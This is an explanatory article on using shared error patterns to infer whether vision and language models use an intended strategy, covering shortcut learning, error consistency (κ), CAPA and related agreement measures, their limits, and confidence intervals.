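# Can Shared Error Patterns Show That a Black-Box Model Uses an Intended Strategy?

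## What does it mean to ask whether a model uses the intended strategy?

In error comparison, a researcher gives two systems the same inputs and compares which ones each system gets right and wrong. The researcher needs only black-box access, which means being able to see a system's inputs and outputs. Vision scientists, neuropsychologists, software engineers and machine-learning researchers all use some version of this method, and most hope to learn whether the two systems solve the task in the same way.

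It matters which strategy a model uses because two models can score almost the same on one set of images and still differ on others. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) trained copies of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The training also included artificial images that blend two photographs, such as the shape of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. One copy learned to label that image a chimpanzee, and another learned to label it a lemon. The labels on the blended images were the only difference in training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 101-layer versions scored 78.0 percent with shape training and 77.4 percent with texture training. On sketches, which have outlines and almost no texture, the shape-trained network did better, with 27.9 percent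 against 24.3. On photographs of materials, the texture-trained network did better, with 79.2 percent against 73.3.

### Rule, strategy and mechanism

"How does it solve the task?" can mean several things. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) defines a decision rule as a function from inputs to outputs. The rule specifies the answer for each input, but not how the system arrives at it. A strategy, which the paper also calls an algorithm, is the procedure that produces the answer.

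Their example is two textbook sorting procedures, Quicksort and Mergesort. Quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller in front of it and everything larger behind it, then does the same to each of the two groups. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Given 3, 1, 2, 4, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too. They therefore share a decision rule but use different strategies, and nobody who sees only the input and output lists can tell which program is running.

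The mechanism is whatever carries out the strategy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) adopts a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A laptop can run mergesort, and a librarian can carry it out by hand with index cards. Both use the same strategy, although the two mechanisms have no part in common.

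These distinctions follow the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents its data, and the implementational level covers its physical parts. Strategy belongs to the algorithmic level, and mechanism belongs roughly to the implementational level. The decision rule corresponds only loosely to the computational level, because that level includes the purpose of the computation, and the rule a network has learned may not serve the purpose its designers intended.

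The line between strategy and mechanism also depends on how detailed the description is. Williams and colleagues stress that mechanisms nest, so a single step at one level is a whole mechanism at the next level down. Two programs may both be Mergesort but use different routines to compare two numbers. We can't say whether they "use the same strategy" until we specify how much detail counts.

Researchers easily conflate these levels. Geirhos and colleagues carefully separate rule from strategy in their terminology section, but in their conclusion they infer from error records that networks employ "very different perceptual mechanisms" from people. An error record shows only what the decision rule does on the tested inputs. Inferring the strategy from that record requires an argument, and inferring the mechanism requires a further one.

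### Intended strategies and shortcuts

A model's intended strategy is the way its designers want it to solve the task. The designers of an image classifier, for example, usually want it to recognise a cow from the animal itself. A shortcut is a strategy that works on the usual test inputs but relies on cues the designers did not intend, such as the grass that cows tend to stand on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. In one, a classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

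They also built a toy version to show why accuracy fails to expose such things. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Researchers usually test a model on a random held-back portion of the same data, where all three cues are as reliable as they were in training. The network did very well on that test. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position. Shape was the intended cue because the designers wanted the network to use it, but nothing in the training pictures marked it as such.

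A model can score well on a real benchmark by using an unintended cue. The BagNets of Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, for example, classify images from small patches without using how the patches are arranged. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet photographs, and one with patches of 33 by 33 pixels did so for 86.4 percent. An unrestricted network of the same basic design reached 92.9 percent.

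A second problem with accuracy is that it doesn't show whether two models make the same errors. Suppose each classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. They could misclassify the same 100 images, or they could have no errors in common. If their errors were independent, they would share about ten.

Animals can also succeed by using an unintended strategy. *Shortcut Learning* recounts a story from the neuroscientist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that learned to navigate a maze. The rats seemed to be distinguishing fine differences in colour, which they see poorly, but they were actually smelling the paint. The experimenters had made what the paper calls a "same strategy assumption" by treating humanlike performance as a sign of a humanlike strategy.

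No test of a model's answers can detect an unintended strategy that gives the intended answer to every possible input. A model using such a strategy would rely on cues that nobody intended, but its decision rule would be the intended one, just as Quicksort and Mergesort use different steps to produce the same sorted list.

### Why errors might carry information

In 1964 David Green, a hearing researcher, proposed "molecular psychophysics." Psychophysics is the study of how responses depend on physical stimuli, and its data are usually averages, such as the share of faint tones a listener detects. Green wanted theories to predict the response to each individual stimulus. As Geirhos and colleagues recount in *Beyond accuracy*, he also foresaw that accuracy would stop being a good way to choose between models of perception once the models became good enough.

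Later hearing experiments support his view. Listeners try to detect a tone in noise, and the experimenter plays the same noise recordings repeatedly to measure how hard each one is. A model then has to predict which recordings are hard, as well as how hard they are on average. Several classical models of two-eared hearing get this wrong. Their predictions follow differences in sound energy between the recordings much more closely than the listeners' results do.

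Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same output when they run to the end. If each is stopped after one round, Quicksort has only divided the list around its first number, and Mergesort has only sorted each half. Given the list 3, 1, 2, 4, the interrupted Quicksort produces 1, 2, 3, 4, which is correct, while the interrupted Mergesort produces 1, 3, 2, 4. Given 2, 1, 4, 3, Mergesort produces the correct order, while Quicksort produces 1, 2, 4, 3. Because the interrupted programs fail on different lists, someone who knew both procedures could work out which was running from the failures alone. Such lists are diagnostic inputs, meaning inputs on which rival strategies lead to different answers.

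Li and colleagues found something similar in a smaller experiment with 200 ImageNet classes. Their shape-trained network was good at recognising obelisks but bad at fur coats, whose outline could belong to many garments. Their texture-trained network was good at brain coral but bad at trolleybuses, whose sides can carry any advertisement. Williams and colleagues describe behavioural "signatures" of algorithms, and they include patterns of failure in the evidence that researchers should use when searching for mechanisms.

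An error signature can be noticed easily and still be misinterpreted. In the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks tended to call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, and many researchers concluded that such networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the elephant skin in such images includes fragments of contour and covers the background as well as the animal, so the texture class fills more of the image. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but 28 percent when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts. They argue that the network relies mostly on local shape. Both teams agree that these networks differ from people, but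 they disagree about how to describe the strategy, and an experiment that compares only two cues cannot show that a network relies on a third.

### Whose errors to compare with

Every error comparison needs a reference system, the person, program or model whose mistakes serve as the standard. Vision research usually uses people, which assumes that people use the intended strategy. People have no code to inspect, so the evidence for this assumption is also behavioural and open to the same doubts. Burgert and colleagues point out that participants in the 2018 experiments answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In their own experiment, which used buttons labelled with words, people still did worst when the shapes of parts were missing, although they kept 76 percent of their accuracy.

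Using people as the reference also assumes that their errors come from their strategy. But people get tired and press the wrong button. In these experiments they saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, so some of their mistakes come from having so little time. Designers may also not want a model to share people's mistakes. If radiologists overlook a certain kind of faint tumour, a model that overlooks the same tumours is more like them but worse at finding tumours. *Shortcut Learning*, by Geirhos and colleagues, makes the general point that in medicine and other safety-critical work the aim may be to improve on human performance, in which case the human decision rule is not the intended one.

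If the reference is a program built to follow the intended strategy, there is no doubt about what it is doing. But a program that carries out an ideal procedure perfectly makes no errors to share. Error consistency (κ), the usual chance-corrected measure of agreement, is then zero for any model that makes at least one mistake, including a model that follows the same procedure but occasionally slips. To get errors from the program, the researcher has to handicap it, as with the interrupted sorting above. The errors then reflect the handicap as much as the strategy, and the researcher has to assume that the model under study has a similar handicap. A program can also serve as a reference for a shortcut. A BagNet cannot use the overall arrangement of an object, so a model that failed on the same photographs would at least be suspected of using a similar shortcut.

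The third option is another model. CORnet-S is a network with brain-inspired feedback loops, and its makers had presented it as the best current model of the primate visual system. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues found that it shared far more errors with an ordinary ResNet-50 than with people. This result is useful for judging whether the loops made a difference. But researchers dispute what strategy ResNet-50 uses, as the argument over texture shows, and agreement with a system that nobody understands can show at most that the two systems are alike. It can't show what strategy either one uses.

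### Two inferences

People draw two conclusions from error records. The first is that two systems use different strategies if they agree no more than expected by chance on which inputs they get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues endorse this inference, reasoning that systems with the same strategy should fail on the same inputs. But that premise does not always hold, since two copies of Mergesort on two computers with randomly failing memory would make unrelated errors.

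The other conclusion runs from shared errors to a shared strategy, and anyone hoping to certify a black-box model would need it. Geirhos and colleagues reject it in their terminology section, where they call similar errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. A few paragraphs later, however, they slip and gloss agreement above chance as "similar strategies" when explaining their measure. Suppose that Quicksort and Mergesort both receive numbers stored as text, and so both place 10 before 9. They will produce the same wrong lists every time, even though their strategies still differ. Shared errors count in favour of a shared strategy only if there is some reason to think that a system with another strategy would have got those inputs right.

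## How is agreement in errors measured?

Most comparisons of errors between people and vision models use error consistency (κ), which Geirhos and colleagues set out in *Beyond accuracy*. Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 to check how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories, and Geirhos and colleagues applied it to records of right and wrong answers.

Both systems have to respond to the same inputs. The order of the inputs makes no difference to an ordinary image classifier, but people make more mistakes as they tire. If everyone saw the images in the same order, they would share errors near the end of the session because they were all tired. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the images separately for each person.

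### Calculating κ

The researcher first scores each trial as right or wrong. Suppose systems A and B classify the same 1,000 images. A makes 200 errors, B makes 300, and both fail on 150 images. These numbers fill a two-by-two table.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| **A wrong** | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The systems agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is (650 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.80.

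That sounds high, but accurate systems agree often just because both are usually right. Two systems that are each 95 percent accurate and make unrelated errors will agree on about 90.5 percent of inputs. The researcher therefore calculates how much agreement to expect if the errors were independent, meaning that A's failure on an image makes B neither more nor less likely to fail on it. If p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, then

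expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

The first term is the chance that both systems are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Here they are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the expected agreement is 0.62. If A and B were independent, they would share about 60 errors, but they share 150.

Finally, κ is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

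κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 0.47.

κ may be easier to understand in terms of disagreements. Independent systems with these accuracies would disagree on 380 images, but A and B disagree on only 200. The difference of 180 is 47 percent of 380, so κ is about 0.47. If A and B never disagreed, κ would be 1, and if they disagreed as often as independent systems do, it would be 0. κ is negative if they disagree more often than that. For example, if A and B had no errors in common, they would disagree on 500 images, and κ would be about −0.32.

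The name "error consistency" is a little odd, since the 650 images that both systems classify correctly also count as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues defend it by arguing that accurate systems make few errors, and that those few trials are the most informative. The name also makes sense because, once we know how many errors each system makes, the number of shared errors determines the rest of the table, so the 650 joint successes add no evidence beyond the 150 joint failures. If A and B shared ten more errors while their error totals stayed the same, there would also be ten more images that both got right.

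Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the shared errors into two parts. They study pairs of language models that both accept a false claim, but the formula holds for any two error records. If e1 and e2 are the error rates and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two records, then

shared-error rate = e1·e2 + ρ·√(e1(1 − e1))·√(e2(1 − e2)).

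For A and B, the formula gives 0.15 = 0.06 + 0.09, with ρ at about 0.49. The correlation is close to κ here, and the two are equal when the systems have the same error rate. Of the 150 shared errors, 60 are expected from the two error rates alone, so only the other 90 could be evidence of anything the systems have in common.

On images like the cat with elephant skin, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired CORnet-S. Since people's errors agree far from perfectly with each other's, a model shouldn't need a κ near 1 with people for its errors to count as humanlike.

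In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) use agreement between people as the standard. They gave 45 vision models 80 silhouettes that ten people had already classified. They replaced the single human's right or wrong score with the share of the ten who recognised each silhouette. If seven people recognised it, a model that also did so gets 0.7 towards its observed agreement, and a model that failed gets 0.3. The result equals the model's average observed agreement with each person. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 matched the average κ between two people.

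### κ as a rate of copying

A κ of 0.47 is hard to interpret on its own. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer an interpretation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In their model, B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a randomly chosen fraction of the trials. On the other trials, B ignores A and is right or wrong at random, at a fixed rate. They prove that if A and B have the same accuracy, κ equals the fraction of trials on which B copies A.

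For example, suppose systems A and B are both 80 percent accurate, and B copies A half the time. They always agree on the copied half. On the other half they agree 68 percent of the time, as expected if they are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Their overall agreement is 0.84, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied fraction multiplied by a correction factor. The top of the factor is the disagreement expected between two independent systems that both have the accuracy of the system being copied. The bottom is the disagreement expected between A and B. If B copies A, the factor is 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84, and B must copy 56 percent of the time to produce the table above. If A copies B, the factor is 0.42 / 0.38, or about 1.11, and A must copy 43 percent of the time. The same table fits both stories, so it can't tell us who is copying whom.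 (Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can go, and a κ from a few hundred trials is quite uncertain.)

The same table could also arise without A or B copying the other. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images are hard and 800 are easy. A fails on 80 percent of the hard images and 5 percent of the easy ones, while B fails on 90 percent and 15 percent. Within each group, their errors are independent. They then share 144 errors on the hard images and 6 on the easy ones, for a total of 150. A still has 200 errors in total and B has 300. κ is zero within each group but 0.47 across all 1,000 images.

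"Copying" is therefore a statistical model of the agreement, not a finding about its cause. Klein and colleagues use it to generate artificial records with a chosen κ, so that researchers can work out how many trials an experiment needs. The chance agreement in κ is calculated by assuming that each system is as likely to fail on one input as on any other. Anything that makes some inputs harder than others for both systems will therefore raise κ above zero, as with the hard and easy images.

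### Taking account of the wrong answers themselves

Error consistency records only whether each answer was wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two equally accurate classifiers, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. If they fail on the same pictures, κ is 1, even though most people would find the second classifier much stranger.

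The same paper compares this to marking an exam. A teacher learns something when two students get the same multiple-choice question wrong, but learns more when they keep choosing the same wrong options, since the students may share a misunderstanding. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because a badly worded question may have misled them both.

A simple way to use this information is to count how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the questions both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure agreement this way in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They leave out the other questions because two accurate models will agree on many answers just by being right. Suppose our 1,000 inputs are four-option questions, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 90 of their 150 shared errors. Their agreement when both are wrong is then 0.60, about the average that Kim and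 colleagues found for pairs of language models on one leaderboard. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 0.33. This random baseline falls as the number of options rises, and it was 0.127 on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options.

This measure leaves out how often the systems fail together. Two models that share only two errors, and happen to choose the same wrong option both times, get the maximum score of 1. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) avoids this by starting from every question that at least one model gets wrong. There are 350 such questions for A and B. Both fail on 150 of them, or 43 percent, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 150. The product, 26 percent, is the share of the 350 questions on which A and B make the same mistake. Reporting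 the two factors separately shows whether a high score comes from failing together or from choosing the same wrong answer.

### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which keeps the form of κ but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, if the researcher has access to them.

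For each question, the researcher multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and adds up the results over all the options. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. The average over all the questions is the observed agreement. For the expected agreement, let q1 and q2 be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options. Then

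expected agreement = q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2) × 1/(n − 1),

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

CAPA includes the fraction 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options, because two independent models that are both wrong won't always choose the same wrong option. If n varies, the researcher averages the fraction over the questions. If a model gives only an answer, the researcher assigns that answer a probability of 1. With two options, only one is wrong, so CAPA without probabilities is the same as κ.

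A and B give only answers, and each question has four options. They agree on the 650 questions that both get right and on the 90 where they choose the same wrong option, so the observed agreement is 0.74. The expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58, and CAPA is 0.16 / 0.42, or about 0.38. The table below shows how the measures change with the number of identical wrong answers.

| Identical wrong answers, out of 150 shared errors | κ | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
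|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 90 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

CAPA is still positive in the top row, where A and B never choose the same wrong option. This is because they are both right on 650 questions, while independence predicts 560. So a positive CAPA doesn't by itself show that two models make the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the use of probabilities with two questions that have two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second. The other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and κ is 1. Answers sampled from the two models would match with probability 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, averaging 0.61. Both models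 give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore only about 0.21.

Whether using probabilities is an improvement depends on what we want to know. Goel and colleagues motivate it with two pairs of models. In the first pair, one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and the other splits it 51 to 49, so they choose different answers despite being nearly identical. In the second pair, the splits are 99 to 1 and 51 to 49, so the models choose the same answer with very different confidence. But their formula barely separates these cases, since answers drawn at random from the models' probabilities match about 50 percent of the time in the first pair and 51 percent in the second. CAPA can even be low for two exact copies of one model. If the model always gives its favoured option 60 percent and that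 option is correct half the time, the copies score 0.04. A low CAPA between two unsure models is therefore poor evidence that they work differently. When the reference system is a person, there are usually no probabilities, so only the version based on plain answers is available.

### What counts as chance among wrong answers

CAPA's expected agreement and the random baseline of Kim and colleagues both assume that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But models choose some wrong options much more often than others. Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different language models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would if errors were spread evenly.

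They instead estimate chance agreement from other models. For each pair among their 38 models, they measure how often the wrong answers of the other 36 match on the same questions. If that rate were 0.60 on the questions that A and B both miss, then their 90 identical answers out of 150 would be what we would expect by chance. But if all 38 models used the same shortcut and it led them to the same wrong options, the baseline would include the shortcut's effect, and a pair that used it would look no more alike than chance.

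For tasks with fixed categories, such as naming the animal in a photograph, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues estimate chance agreement from how often each system gives each answer. They apply Cohen's formula to the shared errors only and call the result misclassification agreement. Suppose two classifiers both answer "dog" on 80 percent of the images they both get wrong. Even if their answers were unrelated to the image, they would coincide at least 64 percent of the time, and misclassification agreement subtracts this. Goel and colleagues point out that the method doesn't carry over to multiple-choice tests, because the options can appear in any order and "option B" on one question is unrelated to "option B" on the next. The method also needs many shared errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found it less informative on clear images, where both people and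 models made very few mistakes.

### Trial-level and pooled measures

The measures so far compare two systems one input at a time. Researchers can also pool the trials and compare totals, most often with a confusion matrix, which counts how often a system gives each answer for each true category, such as how many cats it called dogs.

Pooling hides which inputs caused the errors. Suppose two classifiers see the same 100 photographs of cats and each calls ten of them dogs. Their confusion matrices are identical, but if they fail on different photographs, they have no errors in common and κ is about −0.11. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) write in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that confusion matrices allow two classifiers' decisions to be compared "without loss of information". This example shows that claim is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues prefer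 trial-level measures because pooling loses this information. They borrow David Green's terms and call pooled measures "molar" and trial-level measures "molecular".

κ loses information of a different kind. If the two classifiers failed on the same ten cats, but one called them dogs and the other called them trucks, κ would be 1 and the confusion matrices would reveal the difference. Misclassification agreement and CAPA would reveal it as well, but they need both systems' answers to every input. Older studies often published only the confusion matrix.

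Class-level error similarity, a measure from Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, pools each system's errors by true category. It leaves out correct answers, since two accurate systems would otherwise look alike just because most of their answers are correct. For each category, it compares how the two systems' errors are divided among the wrong answers. If both systems mostly mistake bears for dogs, they count as similar on bears, even if they get different bears wrong. Categories with more errors get more weight.

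This kind of measure doesn't require matching inputs, so researchers can also use it to compare one group's errors on two different sets of images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues compared people's errors on photographs that had been blurred, faded or otherwise distorted, and found that the errors depended more on how difficult the distortion made the task than on its type. Researchers can't make this comparison with κ unless the same images appear in both sets.

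The choice of measure can reverse a result. Tuli and colleagues compared people with a ResNet and with the Vision Transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer onwards. They used images with altered textures and sorted the answers into 16 categories. The Vision Transformer was closer to people by κ, as its errors fell more often on images that people also found hard. Its errors were also spread across the categories more like people's. But when Tuli and colleagues compared all 240 possible confusions between categories, such as mistaking a car for a truck, the ResNet was closer to people. A claim that one network makes more humanlike errors than another is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

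## When does the measure itself mislead?

κ can be low even though two systems fail on almost the same inputs. It can also be high even though neither system has paid any attention to them. Both things follow from how κ is calculated, so a researcher has to rule them out before asking why two systems share errors.

### Unequal accuracy

In the earlier example, systems A and B made 200 and 300 errors on the same 1,000 images, so they can share at most 200 errors. If they shared all 200, they would still disagree on the 100 images that only B gets wrong. Their observed agreement would be 0.90, and κ would be (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74. Their actual κ of 0.47 is almost two-thirds of that maximum, although it looks middling on a scale that ends at 1.

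The highest possible agreement between any two systems is 1 − |p1 − p2|, as Geirhos and colleagues show in *Beyond accuracy*. Putting this into the formula for κ gives the cap. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a rougher limit that needs only the difference d between the two accuracies:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

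For A and B this gives a limit of 0.80, which is too high, because two systems can reach the limit only if one's accuracy is as far above 50 percent as the other's is below it. The exact limits for some other accuracies are as follows.

| Model's accuracy | Highest κ if the reference is 75 percent accurate | Highest κ if the reference is 50 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.20 | 0.50 |
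| 50 percent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75 percent | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90 percent | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 99 percent | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The cap matters a great deal when interpreting the κ of 0.07 between people and ResNet-50 on images like the cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues counted the shape as the correct answer, which ResNet-50 gave on 18 percent of the images and the ten people gave on 62 to 86 percent. The average of the caps for each person is about 0.12, so the observed κ was more than half the maximum possible. Accuracies were even further apart on line drawings. ResNet-50 recognised 14 percent of them, and its κ with a person who recognised 89 percent could not have exceeded 0.04. The difference in accuracy is real and may well reflect a difference in strategy, but it can be seen from the accuracies without calculating κ.

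Dividing κ by its cap, a rescaling of the kind Veli Safak proposed in 2020, works badly where it is most needed. Of the 160 line drawings, ResNet-50 recognised about 22 and the person missed about 18. By chance, we would expect the person to have missed two or three of the drawings that the network recognised. At the cap, the person would have missed none of them, so the whole range from chance to the maximum is only two or three drawings wide.

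A difference in accuracy between a model and people limits how high the κ between them can be. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy leaves κ free to vary because κ depends on which items a model gets right, not just how many, but this is true only below the limit. BEiT, one of their 45 models, recognised 36 percent of the silhouettes, while people recognised 72 percent. Its κ with people therefore could not have exceeded about 0.36, which is below the average of 0.49 between two people.

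Klein and colleagues warn that a model more accurate than people may look less like them just because it makes fewer mistakes. To avoid this, they suggest choosing inputs that the reference gets right about half the time. The numerator and denominator of the correction factor in their copying model are then both 0.5, whatever the tested model's accuracy, so the factor is 1 and κ equals the copied fraction.

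This makes κ easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the cap. A model that is 90 percent accurate can copy at most 20 percent of its answers from a reference that is right half the time, because copying more would push its accuracy below 90 percent. As the table shows, a strong model can copy more of its answers from a reference that is 75 percent accurate.

### Inputs that are too easy or too hard

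If both systems are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, as with the flawless reference program, κ is zero because the two systems agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

κ can mislead well before classifiers reach perfect accuracy. Suppose two classifiers each get 990 of 1,000 images right. Each error they share raises κ by about 0.10, compared with only 0.005 for A and B. If three images were wrongly labelled and both classifiers gave the right answer, those answers would count as shared errors and would be enough to produce a κ of about 0.29.

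In many comparisons with people, the model's high accuracy now limits how large κ can be. Model-vs-Human, a benchmark that Robert Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021, tests object recognition on sketches, silhouettes and photographs with blur, noise and other distortions. Some models are now more accurate than people on some of these distortions. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated that the highest average κ any set of answers could achieve with the people in the benchmark is 0.674. A model can reach that value only with an accuracy of about 67 percent, and the best possible κ falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The benchmark rewards both accuracy and κ, but no model can get the top score on both.

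The same calculation shows that agreement between people is not an upper limit on a model's agreement with them. Two people in the benchmark have an average κ of 0.43, well below 0.674. Suppose that each person recognises half of the images 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, independently of other people. Two people then have a κ of 0.64. A model that recognises exactly the easier half has a κ of 0.80 with each of them, because its responses have no random variation. This higher agreement needn't mean that the model resembles a person more closely than another person does.

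Making the images harder brings back some errors, but if the images are too hard, people may just guess. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues grouped the distorted images in Model-vs-Human by how much less accurate people were on them than on undistorted images. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than they might have by guessing. Their κ with each other was very low in the hardest group, as we would expect if their answers were mostly guesses. Xu and colleagues leave this group out when they compare models with people.

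In the same study, the ranking of models changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks such as ResNet were closer to people than vision transformers were on moderately difficult images, but the order reversed on harder ones. An average over all levels of difficulty therefore depends partly on how many images the experimenter happened to include at each level.

### How many trials are enough?

κ is also noisy. For A and B, with 1,000 images, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.53. If the proportions were the same but there were only 100 images, it would run from about 0.28 to 0.67.

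Klein and colleagues calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. The researcher draws N images at random from the N in the experiment, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn image keeps both systems' results. The researcher calculates κ for this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the κ values as the interval.

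Klein and colleagues also simulated pairs of equally accurate systems with a true κ of 0.5. Even with 400 trials, the intervals for κ were about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models that Model-vs-Human had reported. The intervals were even wider for systems that were almost always right or almost always wrong.

With few trials, the estimates for these very strong or very weak systems were also too low on average. A system that is 99 percent accurate has a 20 percent chance of making no errors in 160 trials. When that happens, κ is zero, even if the system's errors would have closely matched the other system's in a longer experiment. These zeros pull the average down, so small experiments tend to make strong models look more independent than they are.

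Their significance test simulates pairs of independent systems. The researcher doesn't know the real systems' true accuracies, so each simulation first draws a plausible accuracy for each system, given its number of correct and incorrect answers. It then generates two unrelated records of correct and incorrect answers and calculates κ. The p-value is the share of simulations in which κ is at least as far from zero as the observed κ. A small p-value is evidence against independence, but it doesn't show that the agreement is large, or that one model agrees with people more than another does.

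Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system, with accuracy around 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. This accuracy target is in tension with their advice to use a reference that is right half the time, which makes κ easy to interpret. The target follows normal practice in psychophysics, which aims to keep participants motivated without making the task too easy. Many experiments are much smaller than Klein and colleagues recommend. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test used 80 images. The best model on that test, Claude Opus 4.6, had a κ of 0.59 with people. The average between two people was 0.49, which falls within the interval for the model's κ.

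The choice of people is another source of uncertainty, and adding images doesn't reduce it. In the silhouette test, κ between pairs of the ten participants ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a different ten might have set a noticeably different standard.

### Which benchmark results survived?

Model-vs-Human reported its κ values without confidence intervals, so Klein and colleagues calculated intervals from its data. The benchmark compares each of 52 models with several people in every condition, then averages the results over people, over the levels of each distortion, and finally over the types of distortion. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped this calculation 10,000 times.

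The main result held, as people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. The finer ranking did not hold up as well, since every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable, though. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the ranking in each bootstrap sample using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.88, which means that about 94 percent of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives this as an 88 percent chance, which overlooks the subtraction.)

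Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is also a rather strict test for telling the models apart. All the models are tested on the same images, so an unusual sample of images tends to push their scores in the same direction. A researcher can instead calculate the difference between two models' κ values in every bootstrap sample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. Athreya and Malladi note that this would give tighter comparisons than the separate intervals they plot. This test might confirm some of the differences that Klein and colleagues call unresolved.

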